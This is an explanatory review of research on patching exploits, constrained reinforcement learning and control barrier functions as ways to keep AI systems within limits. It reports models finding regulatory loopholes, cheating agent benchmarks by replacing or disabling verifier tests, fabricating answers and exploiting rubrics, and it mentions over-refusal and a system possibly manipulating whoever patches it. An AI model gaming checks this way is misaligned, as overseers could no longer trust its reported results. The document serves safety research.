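Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a system could generalize from the patches it receives. For example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and later a red one, and the owner adds a rule each time. The robot could infer from these rules that it should not break vases of any colour. Armstrong hoped that enough varied patches might teach a system restrictions very different from any it had received, but he left open whether this would work. The system might instead learn to manipulate the person issuing the patches.

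The vase example is easy because one familiar concept covers all the patches. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives a harder example, in which an AI learns to make burritos that are safe to eat. Showing it a burrito poisoned with botulinum may not teach it to avoid ricin, and showing it both may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. Many boundaries between safe and unsafe burritos fit the examples, and the simplest one may class some poisoned burritos as safe.

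This objection is weaker now because today's language models already have concepts of poison and cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 nearly stopped cheating when its instructions included a general ban on writing code to fit flawed tests, though other parts of the instructions changed too.

However, a learned concept is still a proxy, and a large enough search can get past it, as Wachi and colleagues showed for safety filters. Armstrong's suggestion therefore answers the argument if learning from patches changes what the system searches for. If it only changes what is forbidden, the system will need fewer patches but may never stop needing them.

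### Turning every exploit into a rule

An early example of forbidding a machine's exploits comes from a naval wargame tournament around 1980. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko helped design fleets under rules that required each side to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. It proposed using warships as tenders so that they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the swapping rule for the 1982 tournament. By Lenat's account, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one that could be exploited by having a damaged ship sink itself so that it didn't slow the fleet.

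In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested repeated patching on SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems they built. Thirty-two are real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, with their later amendments removed. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those invented systems into fictional worlds.

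For each rule system, they trained an open-weight language model with 30 billion parameters. Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads the regulation, the scoring criteria and all the rules added so far, and writes six strategies. It does not see the simulator's list of possible actions or their effects.
2. A second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates each strategy into actions from that list, works out their consequences and adds up the points.
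3. A strategy that breaks a rule earns no reward. One that complies earns 0.5, or 1 if it also beats the best earlier score, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the round.
4. Training adjusts the model to make strategies with above-average reward more likely.
5. Gemini turns each successful exploit into a new rule, which the model will see in the next round.

The highest reward goes to strategies that obey every rule and still beat the record. Finding a loophole is one way to do that, so the model can be rewarded for finding loopholes even though nobody tells it to look for them.

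In the airline-ticket system, for example, the traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 for arriving. One strategy the model found was to book a cheaper flight with a layover at the real destination and skip the last leg. The model recommended carry-on luggage, because the airline sends checked bags to the ticket's final stop, and advised against linking a frequent-flyer account that the airline could penalise.

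After ten rounds, or 60 strategies per system, the model had found loopholes matching an average of 61.25% of the amendments regulators had made to the 32 real regulations. Of the strategies it found, 90.85% matched at least one of those amendments.

These figures show that ordinary reward training can find real loopholes, but they are weaker evidence that patches lead the model to find new ones. The first strategy the model found in each system already matched 44% of the amendments on average, before anyone had patched an exploit. One strategy can match many amendments, and the airline strategy matched nine out of ten. Liu and colleagues also drew 60 strategies from the untrained model without adding any patches, and these matched 53.75%. When they added patches but did not train the model, the share fell to 42.81%. Training clearly helped a model that faced patches, but measuring what the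 patches contributed would also require training a model without them.

The loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have remembered some of them from its original training data. The fictional systems reduce this problem, and the trained model still found 52% of the loopholes planted in them. Sampling the untrained model found about 61%.

### Larger penalties and longer runs

Liu and colleagues also tried strengthening the existing rules. Each scoring system subtracts points for bad outcomes, such as 100 for a suspended social media account. The researchers multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. This makes sense if a typical loophole avoids the penalised outcome.

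Restricting the training process was little more effective. On three of the real regulations, the undefended model recovered 70% of the amendments on average. The most effective defence, making the model's choice of words much less random, cut this to 57%. It worked by making the strategies less varied, which would presumably also hinder the search for good ones. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour, or resetting part of it every three steps, left recovery between 67% and 73%. Some of these runs recovered more than the undefended one, so small differences may be noise.

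Ten rounds are too few to show whether a search runs out, so they extended five of the runs to 100.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Amendments recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 80% |

Scores mostly levelled off early, while the number of loopholes kept growing. Many of the new rules addressed an exploit's wording but not its mechanism, so later strategies often used the same mechanism, reworded to fit the rules better. This is close to what Arbital predicts, and it also bears on Armstrong's suggestion. By the end, the model had dozens of patches from which to infer the rules' purpose, but its reward depended on complying with them as written. When asked to judge the loopholes it had found, it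 flagged only 37% as exploitative.

The patches had some effect. In most systems the best scores came early, so later loopholes generally earned lower scores, though the experiment did not measure whether they were also less harmful. In the final round, the pass rate was 0% in four systems and 17% in the fifth. The patches may have closed nearly every loophole the model could find, or the rules may have become so numerous that the model struggled to write anything compliant. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations because the loop never checks whether the rules still allow an honest strategy.

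Liu and colleagues report that discovery levelled off sooner in the fictional regulations, which had planted loopholes, than in the real ones. The difference is modest, with coverage rising after the first strategy by 17 percentage points in the real regulations and 11 in the fictional ones. But it is what one would expect if planted loopholes are few and real regulations have many interacting weaknesses.

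Language models also do most of the measuring. Gemini simulates the outcomes, writes the patches and decides whether a strategy matches an amendment. Its matching decisions agreed with human judgements on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, and human annotators accepted about 90% of its translations of strategies into actions.

The model may also have learned to exploit the simulator rather than the rules. When shown two of its plans and asked which would score higher, the model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is some evidence that it didn't, but training can favour plans that suit a simulator's quirks even if the model cannot tell which plans those are.

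Four other open-weight models found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes, so the behaviour is not limited to one model. But the paper does not establish a scaling law, a formula for how discovery grows with a model's size or training. Whether more capable systems generally break limits more often is a separate question.

### Patching against an outside attacker

SocioHack counts the exploits one model finds during its own training. To learn how well a patched system resists attack, a developer also needs an attacker that took no part in the patching. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, using verifiers, the programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task. One language model tried to pass without doing the task, and a second patched the verifier after each success. To check that honest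 work still passed, they used a fixed reference solution on one benchmark and a third model on the other. They then told a stronger model to attack the patched verifiers.

On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the attacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after 14 rounds. That attacker could read the verifier's code. The stronger model attacked from outside the loop without access to the code, and its success rate fell from 76% to 0% by the eighth round.

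Results were weaker on Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, where the success rate fell from 39% to 17%. The patched verifiers there also accepted fewer honest attempts, 65%, down from 76%. Some flaws could not be patched. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file repeatedly so that nobody can recover it, but the verifier cannot distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

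Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, alternated attacks and patches on four benchmarks with fairly secure designs. Within three rounds, the attacker could not cheat on any task in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, though a stronger attacker might have found more exploits. Other benchmarks had basic design flaws, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process. Patching these benchmarks stopped the original exploit, but a new attack soon succeeded. Wang and colleagues conclude that such flaws need to be fixed by changing the design rather than by patching.

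*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking, which helps explain the mixed results. In the first, the task environment has a gap that developers can close by fixing a bug or adding a constraint. In the second, the reward itself is wrong, and developers have to change what they reward. The two overlap, but patching should work better on the first kind, especially if the environment is small and well isolated.

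Open-ended answers are an example of the second kind, because nobody can fully specify what makes a medical report good. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write rubrics, which are weighted lists of what an answer should include and avoid. An adversary then wrote answers that were as useless as possible but still scored well. After the first patch to a rubric, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

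That figure makes patching look worse than it was. Dai and colleagues counted a rubric as exploitable unless an honest answer beat the useless one by at least 0.20, so some rubrics they counted may have scored the useless answer below the honest one. Among the revisions they adopted, the useless answer's average lead shrank from 0.43 to 0.01. But they adopted a revision only if a new attack gained a smaller lead than before, which exaggerates the improvement.

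### Permitting instead of forbidding

Arbital concludes that an AI should choose only from a set of approved strategies, instead of from anything that nobody has forbidden. This excludes any option the designers never considered, which a list of forbidden strategies would allow. A more capable AI can therefore discover new bad options without being able to use them, provided that it cannot get around the approved list.

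The shop could allow only up to four emails and six notifications a week. That would be safe against any channel the agent might discover, but it would also stop the agent from answering customers' questions, which is harmless and profitable, until someone thought to add that to the list.

If a permitted class is too large to list, a system has to learn it. *Conservative concept boundary* proposes learning a narrow concept from good examples. An AI shown many safe burritos would make only burritos like those, so its designers would not have to think of every poison. A narrow concept would also exclude good recipes that differ from the examples.

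Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested a list of permitted files for coding agents. They derived the list from a reference solution, moved the verifier into a separate workspace and copied across only the listed files. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, told to cheat with the help of publicly known exploits, succeeded in 95% of attempts on Terminal Bench without this separation and 18% with it. But when the model could read the verifier's code, the separation reduced its success rate only from 99% to 96%.

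One reason is that an attack can come through a permitted item. In a task to repair Astropy, a software library for astronomers, the first list of permitted items included the agent's whole working folder, so a cheating agent could replace the real tests with its own. The automated repair process cut the list down to the one file that needed changing. The attacker then disabled a function that the verifier used to compare results, and after the next repair it overwrote the function's replacement. In further attacks, it fabricated answers and skipped tests. Opus 5 attacked the final version three times and failed each time.

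Across all the tasks, 15 rounds of repair reduced Opus 5's success rate with access to the code from 96% to 63%. The first two rounds accounted for 19 percentage points of that drop and the last five for 4. Keeping the original list and repairing only the other parts left the rate at 87%, so much of the drop came from narrowing the permitted class.

Hardening the tasks without blocking honest solutions required repeated checks on honest work. With those checks, Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts fell only from 93% before any hardening to 91% afterwards. Without them, it fell to 71%. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 saved solutions, but its file list omitted a file that a new, equally legitimate solution needed. Zeng and colleagues caught the mistake only because their process also has a model attempt each task afresh before it accepts a repair.

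## What does constrained reinforcement learning guarantee when there are several limits?

Unbreakable caps kept the marketing agent safe at every budget. Training rarely offers such caps, because it works through rewards and penalties, and a penalty that was once high enough can become too low. Constrained reinforcement learning tackles this by giving each limit its own penalty and adjusting the penalties during training. (In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what earned more.)

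### Costs, limits and multipliers

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In each state, an agent chooses an action, which brings some reward, may add to several costs and affects which state comes next. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and an episode is one run from start to finish. For a customer-service model, an episode might be one conversation, with a reward for solving the customer's problem and costs for tool calls and rude replies.

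Let $R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward in an episode and $C_i(\pi)$ the expected total of cost $i$. The task is to solve

$$\max_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\pi) \le b_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

The Lagrangian turns the limits into prices:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \,\big(C_i(\pi) - b_i\big), \quad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ is what the agent pays per unit of cost $i$. Primal-dual training alternates between two steps. The primal step improves the policy at the current prices. The dual step measures the costs and changes the prices, using a step size $\eta$:

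$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(C_i(\pi) - b_i)\big).$$

Suppose the limit is four emails a week, the policy averages seven, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The multiplier rises by 1.5, so the next primal step penalizes emails more heavily. The multiplier keeps rising while the average is above four and falls when it is below four, though never below zero. If the process settles at the optimum, each multiplier equals the shadow price of its limit.

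### A fixed penalty and an adaptive one

To compare the two, suppose that emails have diminishing returns, so that $x$ emails a week earn $ax - x^2/2$ dollars. At a penalty of $\lambda$ per email, the agent sends $a - \lambda$ emails. With $a = 6$ and a penalty of 2, it sends four, which is the limit.

The agent then learns to write more persuasive emails, and $a$ rises to 9. Under the fixed penalty it sends seven. An adaptive multiplier that starts at 2 corrects this:

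| Round | Multiplier | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 4.38 |
| Eventually | 5.00 | 4.00 |

The fixed penalty can also be too strict. If $a$ were 5, the penalty would limit the agent to three emails, while the multiplier would fall to 1 and allow four.

The multiplier rises only when the agent violates the limit. Here it has to rise by 3, and each excess email raises it by 0.5, so the agent sends a total of six excess emails before it complies. Those emails are harmless in a simulation, but not if the agent trains on real customers.

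### What the theory promises

The main guarantee is that an optimal policy and finite multipliers exist such that the policy meets every limit in expectation and any limit with slack has a multiplier of zero. This holds if training finds the best policy for any given multipliers, choosing among all randomized policies, and if at least one policy meets every limit with slack (Slater's condition).

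Slater's condition also bounds the multipliers. If some policy $\bar\pi$ undercuts every limit by at least $\xi$, and the best permitted reward is $R^*$, then

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \le \frac{R^* - R(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

In the original shop, emails earn 3 dollars and notifications 2, the limits are four emails and six notifications, and the budget is 12 messages. Sending nothing stays at least four messages below each limit, and the best permitted plan earns 24 dollars, so the multipliers can add up to at most 6. Their actual values are 3 and 2. Tightening the limits shrinks the margin $\xi$, which weakens the bound, so the necessary penalties may become very large.

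A more capable agent has more policies to choose from and may need larger multipliers. But if training finds the optimum, the measured costs stay within their limits however capable the agent is, which is an advantage over a fixed penalty. The problem is that the guarantee covers only the measured costs.

Constrained reinforcement learning guarantees that each limit holds on average, not in every episode. A policy that does something catastrophic in one conversation out of a hundred satisfies a limit of 1%. A designer can make the limit stricter or count catastrophes more heavily, but any limit above zero still permits some of them.

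Constrained reinforcement learning guarantees nothing about costs that nobody measured. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small language models on tasks the models generated themselves, rewarding only task performance. Over 500 steps, refusal of harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%. No multiplier could adjust for this drop, because training did not track refusal.

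The guarantee also assumes that the cost measurements are correct. Language-model training often uses a learned cost model, which is itself a proxy for the real harm. If the policy finds harmful outputs that the cost model wrongly scores as low-cost, the measured cost falls, the multiplier falls with it, and training does less to discourage the real harm.

Finally, Slater's condition is an assumption. It requires a single policy that meets every limit, and the algorithm does not create one. Showing that each limit is achievable separately does not show that such a policy exists.

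### The average can comply when the final policy does not

Even with exact optimization, a further problem arises from the way the multipliers move. Return to the shop with a budget of 12, and suppose it enforces both limits only through multipliers, with a step size of 0.25. In each round, the agent puts all its messages into the channel with the higher profit after penalties, and it sends nothing if neither channel is profitable. Starting with both multipliers at zero, training enters this cycle after four rounds:

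| Round of the cycle | Email multiplier | Notification multiplier | The agent sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 12 emails |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 12 notifications |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 12 notifications |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 emails |
| 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 12 notifications |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | nothing |

On average, the agent sends exactly four emails and six notifications and earns 24 dollars, the most the limits allow. But five of the six policies harass customers, and the shop will deploy whichever one it has when training stops. The shop could instead pick one of the six at random each week. This would be a valid solution to the constrained Markov decision process, but the agent would still harass customers in five weeks out of six.

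Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, study this problem in training from human feedback. In the usual form of this training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. The constrained form adds other learned models, such as one for safety, and requires the language model to reach a minimum average score on each. Standard primal-dual methods generally guarantee convergence only for the average of the policies produced during training, but developers deploy the last one.

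Such training also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. This prevents the abrupt jumps in the shop example, but a weak penalty leaves the policy very sensitive to the multiplier. In one example from Li and colleagues, a model chooses between two answers. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing, and the safety limit allows the first at most 30% of the time. The correct multiplier is 1. With a weak penalty of 0.05, the optimal policy gives the first answer 76% of the time if the multiplier is 0.9, and about 5% of the time if it is 1.1. Ordinary updates kept oscillating in this example.

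Their remedy is an optimistic update, which anticipates the next change in the violation. If the violation has shrunk from 3 to 2, the multiplier moves as though it were already 1, which dampens the overshoot. They prove that with this update the last policy and multipliers approach the optimum, with a bound on the error that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The theorem allows any number of constraints, but it requires Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every allowed answer some probability. The step size in their proof shrinks with the square root of the number of constraints, so nine constraints would require steps a third as large as a single constraint would.

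The result is weaker for an actual neural network, where the final policy reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the errors in each update. The experiments were also narrower than the theorem. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one helpfulness reward and one safety constraint. They deliberately chose step sizes that made ordinary training unstable, and it ended with worse safety scores than optimistic training, which satisfied the constraint. They also used learned models to score the results, so the experiments do not test whether the safety measure was right.

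A different way to avoid oscillation is to find the multipliers before training. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, calculates them using answers sampled from the reference model. For given multipliers, a formula describes the ideal policy, and substituting it into the Lagrangian leaves a smooth convex problem in the multipliers alone. The language model then trains once against the resulting fixed penalties. Nobody has to guess these penalties, because they are calculated from the limits, but they are correct only if the trained network comes close to the ideal policy. Li and colleagues object that a real network may be unable to do so.

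### Several limits on one agent

*CAPO* applies adaptive multipliers to an agent's prompt and leaves the agent itself unchanged. In each round, a second language model uses the current multipliers and examples of failures to rewrite the prompt. The main experiments tested agents in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with limits on transfers to human staff, tool calls beyond those in a reference solution, and the length of the prompt.

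The airline results for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 look much like displacement. The limits were 80 transfers per 100 conversations and 80% more tool calls than the reference. With the initial prompt, the agent exceeded both, with 95 transfers and 92% more tool calls. Three rival methods without adaptive multipliers cut transfers to between 20 and 35, far below the limit, but tool calls rose to between 113% and 152% above the reference. An agent that transfers fewer customers has to do more of the work itself. The prompt from *CAPO* met both limits, with 55 transfers and 77% more tool calls than the reference. It completed 45% of the tasks, while the rivals completed between 45% and 65%.

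*CAPO* met every limit in all six combinations of the three businesses and two OpenAI models, and no competing method did so in more than one. Some margins were very small. For GPT-5-mini in the airline test, excess tool use was 104.9% against a limit of 105%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points over 20 tasks. Another sample of tasks could easily have put it over the limit.

A second version of the method trains the model that rewrites the prompts. The researchers compared it with training the agent directly under fixed penalties, at a lower and a higher setting. For an agent with 8 billion parameters, raising both penalties did not reliably bring it within the limits:

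| Business | Limits: transfers, excess tool calls | Lower fixed penalties | Higher fixed penalties | Adaptive multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 30, 200% | 20, −20%: met | 60, 3%: broken | 0, −79%: met |
| Retail | 30, 60% | 20, 109%: broken | 15, 2%: met | 5, 6%: met |
| Telecoms | 60, 40% | 5, 71%: broken | 10, 115%: broken | 13, 10%: met |

(Transfers are per 100 conversations, and a negative percentage means fewer tool calls than the reference.)

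In the airline test, transfers tripled under the higher setting even though the penalty on transfers had gone up too. The table does not isolate the effect of adapting the penalties, because one method changed the agent and the other changed only its instructions. A cleaner comparison would train the same component under both kinds of penalty.

The nine-constraint airline test also shows that adapting the multipliers doesn't guarantee that every limit is met. The multipliers on tool use and verbosity were large, which put weight on the right problems, but the violations persisted and were often worse on the evaluation tasks than in training. A large multiplier can mean that meeting a limit requires giving up a lot of reward, or that the search has failed to meet it.

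The search failed more severely when the researchers tightened only the airline's tool-use limit, from 100% to 50%. The multiplier rose to its maximum of 10, yet no prompt they found met the limit. Excess tool use in the final test was 92%, up from 80% under the looser limit, and transfers rose from 20 to 95 per 100 conversations. A very large penalty on tool calls can outweigh everything else, including the drawbacks of a transfer that ends the conversation early. But the researchers ran only one search at each setting, with 20 test tasks, and tool use did not fall as transfers rose. The results are consistent with an infeasible limit distorting the whole search, but they don't prove that it did.

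The method also depends on accurate measurement. When the researchers added moderate random noise to the costs that guided the multipliers, the resulting prompts broke a limit in the airline and telecoms tests but not in retail. Of the four step sizes they tried in the airline and telecoms tests, only the default met the limits in both.

### Pushing refusal with and without other limits

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports a stronger experiment on how constraints interact. This is the study of steering vectors in which a push for more refusal at first made the model refuse harmless requests too. The vectors were meant to change other behaviour, such as how readily a model accepts correction, but had weakened refusal as a side effect. Li and Kasneci searched for a component to remove from each vector to restore refusal of harmful requests,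 subject to one limit on needless refusals and another on changes to the vector's intended effect.

The experiment covered every combination of the two limits on one model and one behaviour. The figures below are changes from the unsteered model. Attack success is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer, and the intended effect is scored out of ten.

| Limits in force | Attack success | Needless refusals | Intended effect |
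|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +1.6 points | −1.8 points | +1.8 |
| Intended effect only | +0.2 points | +13.2 points | +1.5 |
| Needless refusals only | −0.7 points | +9.8 points | −1.3 |
| Neither | −0.7 points | +50.4 points | −4.2 |

Dropping both limits lowered attack success by about two points but raised needless refusals by 52 points. By then, more pressure towards refusal gave almost no extra protection from attacks.

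The table is also evidence about the substantive claim that safety is a joint property. Adding the limit on needless refusals cut them by about 41 points when it was the only limit, and by 15 when the other was already there. The limit on the intended effect also reduced needless refusals, though it did not mention them, because a model that refuses nearly everything cannot show the intended behaviour. Neither limit was sufficient alone. Still, each reduced needless refusals whether or not the other was present, so a developer who tested them separately would have correctly found that both helped, but misjudged how much.

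The repaired vectors worked against attacks that were absent from training. The training limit allowed no increase in needless refusals, but on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such refusals rose by as much as 3.2 points above the unsteered model. Li and Kasneci note that their optimization problem is not convex, so the method cannot guarantee that the final vector meets its limits exactly.

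### When the reward or cost model is wrong

Multipliers control a measured cost, which may stop tracking the real cost as training goes on. The classic experiment on this problem concerns rewards rather than costs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized language models to score well on the imitations. The large model's score, called the gold reward, first rose and then fell, even as the imitation's score kept improving.

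They measured how far optimization had moved a model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ as its square root, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first formula applies to choosing the best of $n$ answers and the second to reinforcement learning, and each has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ selection and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. A larger reward model has a smaller $\beta$, so it allows more optimization before the gold reward declines.

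A fixed penalty on KL divergence did not improve this trade-off. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds, a penalty on distance limits the damage from a bad measure by limiting optimization overall, without improving the measure.

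Developers often combine several reward models, for example one for relevance and another for style. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) reports that correlation between the components strongly affects the point at which increasing each one stops helping. A threshold chosen for one component by itself may therefore be wrong once others are added. The paper uses adaptive multipliers to keep each component within its useful range. These solve the problem of weighting the components, but the thresholds still have to be right for the combination.

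Later work suggests that fresh measurements help. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected new preferences on the latest model's answers and retrained the smaller reward model. They again used a large reward model in place of people. Overoptimization decreased over the rounds, especially when they kept all the earlier data. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant. This process resembles patching a list of rules, except that it patches a learned concept. However, the experiments did not include multiple safety limits, and the language model had only 410 million parameters.

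### Training pressure or capability?

Most of these experiments vary training pressure by changing the number of updates, the number of samples or the size of a penalty. These changes correspond roughly to changes in search budget. The experiments do not show what happens when a more skilful system faces the same limits.

Gao and colleagues compared two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the imitation's score and the gold score was nearly the same, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they cautioned against extrapolating to models that could.

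*CAPO* reports mixed results on whether larger models stay within their limits more reliably. Under fixed penalties, the 8-billion-parameter agent met all its limits in two of six runs, while a 32-billion-parameter agent met them in all six. The larger agent succeeded partly because it did less. Under the higher penalties, it completed no airline tasks and only 2.5% of the telecoms tasks. In a separate test on school mathematics with a limit on answer length, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 81.3% accuracy without exceeding the limit. Smaller models in the same family were less accurate, and larger ones exceeded the limit.

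## How can control rules that work one at a time fail together?

Constrained reinforcement learning assumes that some policy can meet every limit at once. Engineers who design controllers for aircraft and robots have to check this assumption, because a fast-moving machine may be unable to avoid two obstacles even if it could avoid either one alone. They usually have equations for how the machine moves, so they can often calculate where such conflicts will arise.

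### Acting early enough to respect a limit

Suppose a delivery robot must not hit a wall. A rule that only forbids touching the wall is useless, because by the time it applies, the robot can no longer stop. The rule has to restrict the robot while it is still far enough away to stop.

If the robot can brake at up to $a$ metres per second squared (m/s²) and the wall is $d$ metres ahead, it can stop in time only if its speed $s$ is at most $\sqrt{2ad}$. Let $h = \sqrt{2ad} - s$ be the amount by which its speed falls short of that maximum. A control barrier function is a function like $h$. It is at least zero in the states where the designer wants the system to stay, and in each of those states some available action satisfies

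$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Under this condition $h$ may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left, so it never falls below zero.

The condition turns a limit on future position into a limit on current acceleration. If $a = 4$, $\alpha = 1$ and the robot is 8 metres from a wall, the highest permitted speed is 8 m/s. At 4 m/s, the robot may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 6 m/s it has to brake at 1 m/s² at least, and at 8 m/s it has to brake at the maximum of 4 m/s².

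A program called a safety filter usually enforces such rules. It takes the action that the robot's main controller proposes and replaces it with the closest action that satisfies every barrier condition. The main controller can pursue any goal by any method, since the filter checks only the action. But if no action satisfies all the conditions, the filter has no action to return.

A set of states is a viability domain if, from every state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the system in the set from then on. The states with $h \ge 0$ form a viability domain. The larger set of all states in which the robot is not touching the wall fails this test because it includes states where the robot can no longer avoid the wall, such as when it is one metre away and moving towards it at 8 m/s. A designer with two limits can find a viability domain for each, but the overlap of the two domains may not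 be one.

### Two walls and one set of brakes

*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) demonstrates the problem using a vehicle heading into a corner. Its position is $(q_1, q_2)$, and the corner is at the origin. The upper wall restricts the vehicle to $q_1 + \gamma q_2 \le 0$, and the lower wall restricts it to $q_1 - \gamma q_2 \le 0$. With $\gamma = 1$, the walls meet at a right angle. The vehicle approaches from the left along the centre line at speed $s$ and can accelerate by at most 1 unit along each axis.

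If only the upper wall existed, the vehicle could brake and swerve downwards at the same time. Together these would slow its approach to the wall's limit with a deceleration of 2, so it would need a distance of $s^2/4$ to stop. It would need the same distance if only the lower wall existed, because it could brake and swerve upwards. With both walls, swerving away from one takes the vehicle towards the other, so only braking helps. The deceleration is then 1, and the vehicle needs $s^2/2$ to stop.

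The barrier conditions run into the same problem. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the accelerations along the two axes. At a distance of $s^2/4$ from the corner, the conditions for the upper and lower walls are

$$u_1 + u_2 \le -2, \qquad u_1 - u_2 \le -2.$$

The vehicle can satisfy the upper wall's condition with $(-1, -1)$ and the lower wall's with $(-1, 1)$. Adding the two inequalities shows that satisfying both at once requires $u_1 \le -2$, twice the braking available. If the vehicle brakes as hard as it can from there, it reaches the corner at about 71% of its original speed.

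The shortfall in distance is $s^2/2 - s^2/4 = s^2/4$, so it grows with the square of the speed. It is 0.25 units at a speed of 1 and 4 units at a speed of 4. A designer who tested the two rules together at low speed might attribute the small overshoot to imprecise steering.

Whether a more capable vehicle is worse off depends on which capabilities improve. If its maximum acceleration is $a$ instead of 1, the shortfall is $s^2/4a$. A faster engine increases the shortfall and better brakes reduce it, but if the speed doubles, the brakes must be four times as strong to keep the shortfall the same.

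An AI agent that works only in software could get into a similar position. Suppose it is upgrading a customer database under two rules: never leave the database offline for more than ten minutes, and never put untested code into service. The tests take fifteen minutes, and the agent cannot restore the old version once the upgrade has begun. It could obey either rule alone, but if it takes the database offline before running the tests, it has to break one of them. A third rule, that the tests must pass before the database goes offline, would prevent this.

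### Measuring how much room is left

A safety filter discovers a conflict only when it can no longer find a permitted action. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, propose a way to see it coming. In their model, rule $i$ requires the acceleration $u$ to satisfy $c_i \cdot u \ge \beta_i$, where $c_i$ is a direction and $\beta_i$ is the acceleration that the rule requires in that direction. The joint-feasibility margin is

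$$m = \max_{u}\, \min_{i}\, \big(c_i \cdot u - \beta_i\big).$$

The inner minimum is the smallest slack among the rules at a given acceleration. The outer maximum is the largest value of that slack across the available accelerations. If $m$ is negative, no available acceleration satisfies all the rules. If $m$ is positive, it is the smallest slack, in m/s², that the best acceleration leaves.

In their first example, a drone flies away from two radio stations 200 metres apart and must stay within 500 metres of each. It starts 450 metres from both, can accelerate by at most 2 m/s² along each axis, and has a task that pushes it outwards. Yang and He compared starting speeds of 18 and 20.45 m/s under an ordinary safety filter, which in both cases let the drone go on accelerating. Their equations give the following values half a second later for a drone midway between the stations, all in m/s²:

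| | Start at 18 m/s | Start at 20.45 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration that each rule requires towards its station | −3.85 | 2.14 |
| Most that the drone can supply for one rule | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Most that it can supply for both at once | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Margin of each rule alone | 6.24 | 0.25 |
| Joint margin | 5.80 | −0.19 |

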